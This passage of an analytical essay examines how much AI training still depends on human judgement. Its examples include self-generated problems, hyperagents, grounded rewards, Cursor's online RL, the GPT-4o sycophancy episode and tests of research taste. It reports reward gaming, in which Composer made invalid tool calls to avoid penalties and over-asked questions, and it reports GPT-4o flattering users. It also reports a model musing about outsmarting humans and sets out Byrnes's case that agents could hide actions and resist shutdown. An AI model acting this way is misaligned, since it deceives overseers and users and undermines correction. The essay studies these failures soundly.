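Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested whether models choose goals as people do. In their game, a player picks one of six potions to make and tries to work out its recipe. Some recipes contain clues to others. The 175 human players had 144 free choices. They gradually explored even though they got no extra pay for learning recipes, and their choices varied from person to person. Most of the five models either kept making one potion they had already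 worked out or performed surprisingly badly. Repeated runs of the same model also varied little.

Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a university student would, helped only slightly. This is an indirect warning for systems like OMNI, because Molinaro and colleagues measured what models choose for themselves, whereas OMNI needs a model to judge what people would find interesting. A model might be better at one than the other.

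A newer model behaved less narrowly when it had more freedom. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours and gave them no task. Each agent had a body, some blocks, a rock and a ring. The island reset every hour, but each agent kept its notes.

The agents built towers, laid out constellations and staged simple versions of bowling and basketball. One threw its ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial to it. Another never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making patterns on the ground. Afterwards, the researchers gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. Agents that had spent time on the island generally beat new agents. Deleting their notes on a technique made them worse at the goal that needed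 it, while deleting a false belief improved their results. Some had found a useful technique that the island's designers didn't know was possible.

No person chose a memorial to a lost ring as a goal, and no reward encouraged it. This is one of the clearest exceptions to the origin claim so far. But the starting files described the agents as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that description, but even these used a model trained on vast amounts of human writing, where bowling and memorials are common. The agents decided what to do and what to write down, but they drew on human culture to do so, as people do.

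*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents that generate their own tasks. It says only that such agents "appear" to choose their own goals, because their underlying software is bounded.

### A model that writes its own problems

Training on majority votes doesn't require people to supply correct answers, but they still supply the questions. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, a single model invents programming problems and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Training began with one trivial program that returned its input.

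The model earns 1 for a correct solution. For inventing a problem, it earns

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves once earns 0.875 and one that it solves four times earns 0.5. A problem that it always or never solves earns nothing. The reward therefore favours problems that are hard but possible.

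A program that runs Python code filters the problems and checks the solutions. It rejects code that crashes, uses forbidden functions or gives different results when rerun. One 7-billion-parameter model gained about 10 points on average across standard coding and mathematics tests, and slightly outscored similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples.

This experiment is stronger evidence against the supervision claim than those with human-written questions, because people neither set the individual problems nor marked the answers. But people still chose Python, the three kinds of problem and the preference for hard ones, and they judged success by human-written tests. Zhao and colleagues also think that people still need to monitor such systems. During training, their Llama model produced reasoning text about outsmarting "less intelligent humans".

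### Programs that rewrite how they improve

The programs that wrote the robot rewards were "hyperagents". Each has one part that does a task and another that edits the program, including itself, so a hyperagent can change how it looks for improvements as well as how it does the task. The underlying language model stays fixed.

Zhang and colleagues started from a very simple program and ran 100 rounds of editing and testing on two tasks at once. In the reviewing task, the program had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. These are the median scores on new test tasks:

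| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the original editing part throughout | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, keeping only the latest version | 0 | 0.116 |
| Earlier system that people customised for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on paper review, so the programs that scored zero must have given their answers in the wrong format. Part of the gain therefore came from learning the right format. The lead over the customised system was also not statistically significant.

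The better evidence comes from moving the evolved editing parts to a new task, marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, they raised the simple starting program's score from 0 to 0.620, while the original editing part typically produced no improvement. Over earlier rounds, hyperagents had added tools for tracking their scores and a memory for lessons without being told to.

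The system keeps every edited version that runs, so the important selection happens when it chooses which version to edit next. Each version's weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is its score, m is the average score of the best three versions and n is the number of working versions already made from it. If m is 0.6, a version that scores 0.7 and has three successors has a weight of 0.18. A version that scores 0.5 and has none has a weight of 0.27, so the system is more likely to edit the weaker version next. Researchers wrote this rule to stop the search from settling too early on one approach.

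In the main experiments, hyperagents couldn't change this rule, the tasks or the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues fixed these partly for safety and partly to stop programs from gaming their scores. They add that every system has "some fixed boundary". They widened what the system could change to include its method of improvement, but not its objective.

Franceschelli and Musolesi note that self-improving agents need tasks whose results can be tested, which is hard to arrange in creative work. No program can prove that a paper deserved acceptance, so the evaluator for paper review got round this problem by using past human decisions. The standard was therefore entirely human, set by supervision that had already taken place.

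### Two definitions of open-endedness

In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed defining a system as open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. They are novel if later products keep getting harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far. They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes later products easier to predict. Static is not learnable because its history doesn't help the observer predict what comes next. A series of new Go strategies might be open-ended for a human player but not for a stronger program that could have predicted them all.

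Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without ever getting better at anything. They replace the observer with a reward and ask how much an agent has to know to earn it. For an average reward of ρ, the "bit-equivalent" is

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the average reward is at least ρ

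Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the agent's action. Their mutual information, I(θ; A), measures how much the action depends on those facts.

Suppose one of 16 levers gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An agent that pulls levers at random gets 1/16 on average and needs no information. To get 1 every time, it must know which lever gives the reward, which takes four yes-or-no answers, or 4 bits. Learning anything more would not increase its reward.

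On this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to time. The levers are not open-ended, and neither is any environment with a fixed number of actions. Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is an endless row of switches with hidden values. The agent can turn on any number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Only about one switch in six has a positive value, but there are always more to find. Rewards needn't grow without limit, since a version whose rewards stay between 0 and 1 is also open-ended.

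By Zhu and Van Roy's definition, an agent could learn open-endedly from the switches even if any person watching would soon lose interest. An agent that keeps inventing new wallpaper patterns would not count if the reward is for something else. Removing the observer makes the definition more objective, but only once the reward is given. Hughes and colleagues treat people as the observers who matter most, which brings their account close to the standard claim. Zhu and Van Roy's definition is neutral on that claim because it works the same way whoever or whatever supplies the reward.

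### Learning shaped by simulated evolution

Dupoux and colleagues propose, but haven't built, a learner that combines many of these ideas. System A would learn from observation, as a baby picks up the sounds of its native language. System B would learn from action, as a toddler learns to walk. A controller, System M, would switch between them, using signals such as prediction error, uncertainty and low energy to decide whether the learner should explore, practise, watch someone else or replay old memories.

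System M would stay fixed during the learner's life. A slower process, modelled on evolution, would design it along with the starting state of the other two systems. If φ is the learner's "genetic code", this outer process looks for

φ* = the φ that minimises L(A₀…A_K, B₀…B_K)

where A₀…A_K and B₀…B_K are the successive states of Systems A and B over a lifetime. L is the fitness measure, written here as a loss, so lower is better. A whole lifetime provides just one result, so the search might need millions of simulated lives. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away.

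In their design, people would handcraft only the fitness measure and the environments. The learner would choose its own data, and programs would score each life and select which codes to keep. The learner's everyday goals could come from evolved drives, much as the simulated animal's interest in boxes came from a search. This design would remove far more human decisions than any system built so far has.

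The remaining decisions would matter more, however. Someone designing a household robot would have to decide how much a broken vase counts against a tidy room, and whether mistakes early in life count as much as later ones. Even a good fitness measure could produce drives that cause trouble in a new setting. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge this risk, pointing out that animals evolved to reproduce but can become addicted or harm themselves. People would then have to notice the problem and revise the measure, which is the last of the five points of judgement.

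Researchers could try to do without a handcrafted measure by letting the simulated learners compete to survive and copy themselves. They would still build the learners' world, and what was scarce or dangerous there would affect which learners survived. But the researchers would have much less control over the goals the learners developed, and no particular reason to expect the learners to be useful.

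## Deployed systems that learn from users and outcomes

A learner that evolved in a simulated world might be useful to nobody, but a commercial product already has users, and its makers can train it on what those users accept, keep, complain about or achieve. They may then need fewer paid raters, but they still have to decide which of these signals to trust.

### Grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton set out the best-known plan for learning from outcomes. They object to training on "human prejudgement", their term for experts rating a model's answers before anyone has tried them out. An expert might reject a cake recipe because of an odd ingredient, though the cake would have tasted good. Training on such ratings steers the model away from good ideas that its raters don't recognise.

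They instead propose grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. A fitness assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, and a program that designs materials could learn from measurements of strength. People can also supply grounded rewards, for instance by eating a cake and reporting whether they liked it. So the proposal keeps some human judgement, but people judge an action after experiencing its consequences rather than before.

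One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The checker responds almost immediately, while a drug trial takes much longer to give a result. Silver and Sutton accept that such delays would slow learning, and suggest that the delays might also limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

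Silver and Sutton's criticism of raters is persuasive wherever experts can't foresee what will work. But measurements miss things too. For example, a resting heart rate doesn't show whether someone hates their exercise routine. They concede that an agent optimizing a single measurement probably couldn't act as a general assistant that does whatever its users want, so they add a second level.

### The Spanish tutor

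At the lower level, the agent pursues a reward that a neural network calculates from measured signals. At the upper level, feedback from users adjusts that network. Silver and Sutton describe this in words, but a simple version in symbols would be

R = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

w* = the w that maximises F(π_w)

The g are the measured signals and the w are their weights. π_w is the behaviour that earns the most reward R under those weights, and F is how satisfied users are with that behaviour.

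In one of their examples, a user asks for help learning Spanish and the reward is the user's exam results. Suppose the tutor can teach in two ways, with these results out of 100:

| Teaching method | Exam | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| Past exam papers | 85 | 40 |
| Speaking practice | 75 | 80 |

If only the exam counts, the tutor sets past papers. The user then complains that they can't follow a conversation in Madrid, and the upper level moves a share w of the weight to the conversation test. Past papers now score 85 − 45w and speaking practice scores 75 + 5w, so the tutor switches to speaking practice when w is above 0.2. The user never had to rate an exercise or know which method was better.

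People still decide something at each of the five points of judgement:

| Point of judgement | What people decide | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | The user asks for Spanish, developers choose which signals to measure, and examiners define good Spanish | How to turn the request into a first reward |
| Choosing the data or tasks | The user decides when and how much to study | Which exercises to try |
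| Scoring outputs during learning | Examiners write the tests and may mark them | The reward, calculated from the marks |
| Selecting which results to keep | Developers decide whether the tutor stays in service | Which teaching methods to repeat |
| Revising the objective | The user says whether the lessons are helping, and developers decide how that feedback counts | The new weights |

The choice of signals is easy to overlook. If the developers hadn't included a conversation test, the tutor would have kept setting past papers no matter how much weight the exam had.

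Under this scheme, people would do much less scoring, so the supervision claim would hold only in a weak form. The origin claim would be unaffected, because the upper level is meant to make the agent pursue what the user wants.

Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience. Huang and Lin describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written on behalf of Sequoia, which has invested in the company.

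### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that agents of this kind could become extremely capable. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that they would also be extremely dangerous:

1. Any reward that Silver and Sutton suggest can be earned in ways the user would hate. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. The Spanish tutor could bribe or threaten the examiner.
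2. Developers currently deal with such behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again.
3. A sufficiently capable agent would treat being switched off as one more obstacle to plan around, perhaps by hiding what it was doing.
4. The upper level only chooses among possible rewards. If every one of them leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing more cleverly doesn't help.

If an agent's goal is user feedback itself, it can get more by manipulating or coercing the user. Byrnes also points out that an agent may end up with goals other than its reward. People often avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would activate their brain's reward system. An agent could similarly act to stop its developers from changing its goals, and by then it would be too late to correct the reward.

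Silver had already given a partial answer in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that if an agent made so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would detect the distress and switch to a different combination of signals, though he didn't claim to have the answers. The preprint says that people could often correct a bad reward by trial and error, but that this wouldn't guarantee perfect alignment and that long-running agents would give people fewer chances to intervene. This is a reasonable answer for an agent that makes mistakes and accepts correction, but it doesn't address step 3, where the agent interferes with the correction.

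A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that badly specified rewards would also limit an agent's abilities. An agent rewarded for research might write papers that look good but whose ideas don't work, so companies would have to solve much of the problem of specifying rewards before building a very capable agent. Byrnes answers that they could delay the reward until the result was beyond doubt. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, the owner can wait until the money is in the bank. The agent would be profitable and still care only about the reward. He accepts that this wouldn't work for AI safety research, where experts can believe bad arguments for years.

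Another commenter thinks the outcome depends on when the usual fixes stop working. Companies will have to invest in better ones if they fail early, and AI may already have helped to solve the problem if they fail late. The danger is that they fail in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet do reliable safety research.

Step 4 is the least secure part of the argument, because Byrnes supports it with examples and a challenge to propose a reward he can't break. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists but nobody has found it. If he is right, people will have to make better and earlier judgements about the objective, because they may not be able to revise it.

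### Cursor's code completion

Some products already learn from their users' reactions. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on whether people accept its suggestions.

In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

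0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

With these numbers, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Users provide the scores, but the engineers set the penalty for an unwanted suggestion. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

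The training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, since an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions to it and updates the model again. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours at the time, when Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. So the model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion.

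Pressing Tab is closer to a quick rating than to a grounded reward, because the programmer usually accepts the code before running it. In an open-source imitation of the system, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion also counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if they are still reading it.

### Cursor's coding agent

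Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious setbacks.

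In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are small, and Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. But whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than a Tab press, because the programmer has had more time to see whether the edit works.

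Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved the tool calls it makes to read files or run commands. Cursor used to discard any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and avoided the penalty for failing. The engineers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and penalising them. The fault was in a data-filtering rule that had probably looked like routine cleaning.

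The other problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Composer made fewer and fewer edits. The engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. In both of these cases, a higher reward didn't mean a better model. Users' reactions had replaced paid raters, but engineers still had to correct the training by revising its objective.

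Composer is also a borderline case of continual learning, because the learning still happens in the company's training runs. But with a new version every five hours, the product can adapt to its users within a day.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after adding these ratings to its training as an extra reward. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

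OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the thumbs data probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't show how much. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

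OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, though none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI released the model on the basis of these results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

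The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model was obsequious. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had concluded from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

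Human judgement was involved at every stage of this episode, from the ratings and the favourable trial results to the testers' doubts and the complaints, but people were judging different things. Users who tapped a thumbs-up were reacting to one pleasant answer, while the testers were considering how the model ought to behave. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged flattery. Adding more thumbs-up feedback made the model worse by the standard of the testers and the guidelines.

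The episode is limited evidence that the testers have good judgement, since it is a single case that became known because they were right. OpenAI didn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. It still responded sensibly, deciding that behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good, and it began adding tests for flattery. Those tests let a program check future updates for a problem that people noticed.

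This is also relevant to Silver and Sutton's upper level, where user satisfaction adjusts the reward. Byrnes's examples involve coercion, but a system might also get better feedback by praising users.

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media ranking systems learned from users' behaviour long before chatbots did. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether the user would reply, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes. In its own experiments, Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than when they saw the newest tweets first.

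Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether Twitter's ranking also showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking had selected, while hiding them from view, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

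The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers varied.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
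| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, Twitter's ranking matched what people said they wanted slightly better than newest-first order did. It did worse on political tweets, where it also favoured anger most strongly. Like the news site that used Hedge to learn from clicks, Twitter could succeed on its chosen measure and still do badly on another.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted to see. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed.

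A study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found a different pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. People may avoid political opponents more deliberately than they avoid members of other races or religions.

In another version of the simulated feed, Milli and colleagues broke ties by preferring tweets without hostility towards the reader's opponents. This greatly reduced such hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers had thereby added a goal that the participants hadn't asked for. It may well be a good goal, but neither clicks nor survey answers could establish this. The result complicates the standard claim, because three human standards (what holds people's attention, what they say they want and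 what is good for public debate) lead to three different feeds.

The audit covers only one moment on one site. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the simulated feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, many of which the engagement ranking had selected. The effect on readers' opinions may also be brief. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility. Those experiments couldn't detect a slower effect, in which writers learn which kinds of posts the ranking promotes and write more of them.

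### Learning from factory and office records

Some of the evidence about real workplaces comes from tests on their recorded data rather than from deployed systems. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for catastrophic forgetting on data from the engineering company Bosch. The task was predictive maintenance, which means estimating from a machine's data when it will need attention. Replay, which retrains a model on old data, would be the obvious remedy, but factories often can't keep old data because there is too much of it or company rules forbid it.

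Their method, ReCL, reconstructs old examples from the network itself. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that training tends to push a network towards a state in which its weights are roughly a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example:

θ ≈ c₁∇Φ(x₁) + c₂∇Φ(x₂) + …

Here Φ is the network's output, the x are the training examples and the c are numbers. ReCL starts with random inputs and adjusts them until the sum comes close to the network's actual weights. It then trains the network on these reconstructed inputs and the new data.

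For example, in the small model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the gradient for any input is that input. After the model has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1, its weights are also (1, 0), so the old example can be read from them. But the input (2, 0) with c = 0.5 would fit equally well, so a reconstruction may resemble the old data without matching it exactly.

Janetzky and colleagues report that ReCL made large gains on public test sets, on measurements from a precision-machining process at Bosch and on streaming data from its machines. This is good evidence that ReCL can handle realistic industrial data, but it isn't evidence about a network that schedules repairs. Such a network changes its own data, because when workers replace a part early, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. ReCL also doesn't change the objective; it helps a network remember how to do a task that people have already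 defined.

*ESCROW* (2026) also uses records, which are feedback from an enterprise system called FinDAS. The researchers replayed four successive 15-day periods, with 210 cases from each, and updated an agent after every period. The agent's success rate on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7 without a stored set of earlier cases to check against, but stayed near 0.84 with one. It handled new cases about equally well either way. This comparison required replaying the same cases twice, which would be difficult in a working office.

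*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes an assistant in daily use on a Bosch production line, which answers maintenance questions using records of past problems. By April 2026 it had answered 10,664 questions. Users flagged 529 answers, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of them were wrong, a confirmed error rate of 3.75 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, since the experts checked only flagged answers. If users missed half of the wrong answers, the rate would be 7.5 per cent. The plant's staff also use the feedback to find gaps in the records, and they decide which records to add first.

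### What companies choose to publish

Cursor and OpenAI wrote the accounts of their own products and chose whether to publish them. Their reports are still fairly good evidence that a method can work at all. For example, Cursor's releases show that a company can update a widely used model several times a day from users' reactions. Admissions of failure are also believable, since a company has little reason to invent them.

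The reports are much weaker evidence of how often such training goes wrong. Cursor described two tricks its engineers caught, but a trick they missed would appear in the company's figures as an improvement. OpenAI explained its mistake after users complained in public, and a subtler change in the model's behaviour might have led to no complaints and no report.

We also can't conclude from these products that people are indispensable. Engineers corrected Composer's reward, but Cursor didn't run a second copy without their corrections to see whether users' reactions would eventually have solved the problem. A company may keep staff in charge simply out of caution. Testing whether a program could do their job would require removing them, and few companies would want to try that on paying customers.

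Outside audits avoid some of these problems because the company doesn't choose the questions. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted what they saw, while Twitter measured how long they stayed. But the researchers could only observe the ranking, whereas Twitter could have changed the ranking's objective for real users and measured the effects over the following months.

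## Studies of whether AI can tell which research results matter

Milli and colleagues learned something about Twitter's feed that the company's engagement figures didn't show, because they asked a different question. Choosing questions and deciding which proposals deserve time and money are large parts of research. In 2026 AI systems became extremely good at solving problems that people had already stated. The evidence that they can judge proposals or choose projects is much weaker, and it is harder to interpret because the experts who would grade the answers disagree with one another.

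### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where a particular function equals zero. It limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. If P(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a smooth curve that estimates it, the conjecture implies that

|P(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

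On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the checks. Lean accepted every file, and a second, independently written checking program accepted everything that the final theorems depend on. Nobody had to judge the proof by eye, but Rubinstein had to explain why the formal statements mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

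Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to work on the problem. He saw how two ideas fitted together in a simpler setting, and steered the search towards a setting where the same combination might work. Claude then did much of the technical work, in an area of number theory that Alpöge says he has not mastered. Among other things, it suggested repeating a step called a theta lift √X times for a sum over the primes up to X.

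People had set solving the Riemann hypothesis as an objective long before there were computers, so its importance didn't come from Alpöge or Claude. On the day of the announcement, Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that many people consider it the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. There was also a $1 million prize for solving it. The proof is very strong evidence that an AI can contribute original ideas towards an objective of that quality, but no evidence that it can find one.

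### Ten failures that already had a score

AI agents have had similar success in research on AI itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic, trying to make other models behave as developers intend. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

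The agents did better than people at work that looks creative, but someone had already identified each failure and worked out how to measure it. The agents could therefore try a method, check the score and keep whatever helped. Agents given only the tests that OpenAI relied on before the GPT-4o update would have had no reason to reduce flattery until a person noticed it.

The comparison is also based on the agents' best methods. It shows how well they could do with a score to guide them, and is weaker evidence about how good their ideas look before anyone has tried them.

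### Choosing between two proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research ideas that have not yet been tried. Models were given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people.

With 92 pairs, 60 per cent is about 55 matches and 77 per cent is about 71. Tossing a coin would give 46 matches on average, and 55 or more about 4 per cent of the time. The score of 55 came from the best of several models, so it is weaker evidence of skill than it would be if only one model had been tested, when it would be fair evidence. If ten models were all guessing independently, the best score would be 55 or more about a third of the time. The safest reading is that the models were clearly worse than people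 and perhaps a little better than chance.

Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). In mathematics, by contrast, newer models do better than older ones.

A score slightly under 50 per cent is consistent with guessing. A score far below that would be stranger, because the model would have to identify what the experts liked and then pick the other proposal. Wang's result agrees with some users' impressions of the same model. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly. These are a commentator's observations, and 92 pairs is a small test. Still, this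 evidence gives no sign that judgement about research improves automatically as models get better at solving problems.

### What agreement with experts measures

The 77 per cent figure shows that people also often disagree about which proposal is better, and this affects how to read the models' scores.

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that an expert identifies it with probability q, and that experts make their mistakes independently. If a single expert provides the label, a second expert will agree with it when both are right or both are wrong:

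agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For this to be 77 per cent, q must be about 87 per cent. A model that picks the better proposal with probability m agrees with the label at a rate of mq + (1 − m)(1 − q).

| Chance that the model picks the better proposal | Expected agreement with the expert |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 64% | 60% |
| 87% (as good as an expert) | 77% |
| 100% | 87% |

A model with perfect judgement would score only 87 per cent, because the test would count every expert mistake as the model's. Using several experts for each label would help, because their independent errors would tend to cancel out.

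Errors that experts share are worse. Suppose that in 20 of the 92 pairs, every expert prefers the more fashionable proposal and is wrong. Scored against the experts' choices, a model that judged all 92 pairs correctly would get 78 per cent, while one that had learned the experts' preference for fashionable proposals could get 100. Asking more experts wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would share the same preference.

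A model that scores near chance probably still has poor judgement, because even a perfect judge should agree with competent experts most of the time. The test is good at detecting such failures, but it couldn't identify judgement better than the experts' own, which is the case that matters most for the standard claim.

### Predicting how research will be received

Expert labels are expensive, but journals and conferences constantly produce records of their decisions. Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents used such records to predict acceptances better than a coin toss, so a program can evidently learn something about what reviewers like.

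Reviewers' decisions are only a rough guide to importance, though. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes what he considers his two best results. He announced the best one as a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk and never wrote it up. The other is in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal, and its proof is "shockingly easy" once the groundwork is in place. No record of acceptances would contain either result, and a model that treated difficulty as a sign of importance would probably underrate the second. Bessis may be wrong about their value, but a model trained on reviewers' decisions would have no evidence either way.

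A model that learned to predict citations would also learn what academic institutions reward, including the parts that researchers complain about. In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out that departments count papers and citations and that postdocs are judged by their publication lists.

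Using the prediction as a reward would make this worse. An agent trained to write papers that a model predicts reviewers will accept could improve its score by doing better research or by imitating the style of accepted papers. Cursor had the same kind of problem with Composer, but researchers in a field might take years to notice that their papers had become less useful while becoming more likely to be accepted.

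### Choosing what to work on

In August 2026, before the full proof, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the attempt it found a new related result that nobody had asked for. It volunteered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out how the result related to earlier research.

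Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, as saying the work showed that AI is "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", beyond solving the particular problems people give it. The article describes the result as a major improvement on decades-old work. Claude had treated an unplanned result as worth keeping, and specialists agreed, so this is an example of an AI selecting a result well. The original request helped, because almost any real progress near the Riemann hypothesis would interest number theorists. Finding an important problem in an area nobody cares about yet would be a much harder test.

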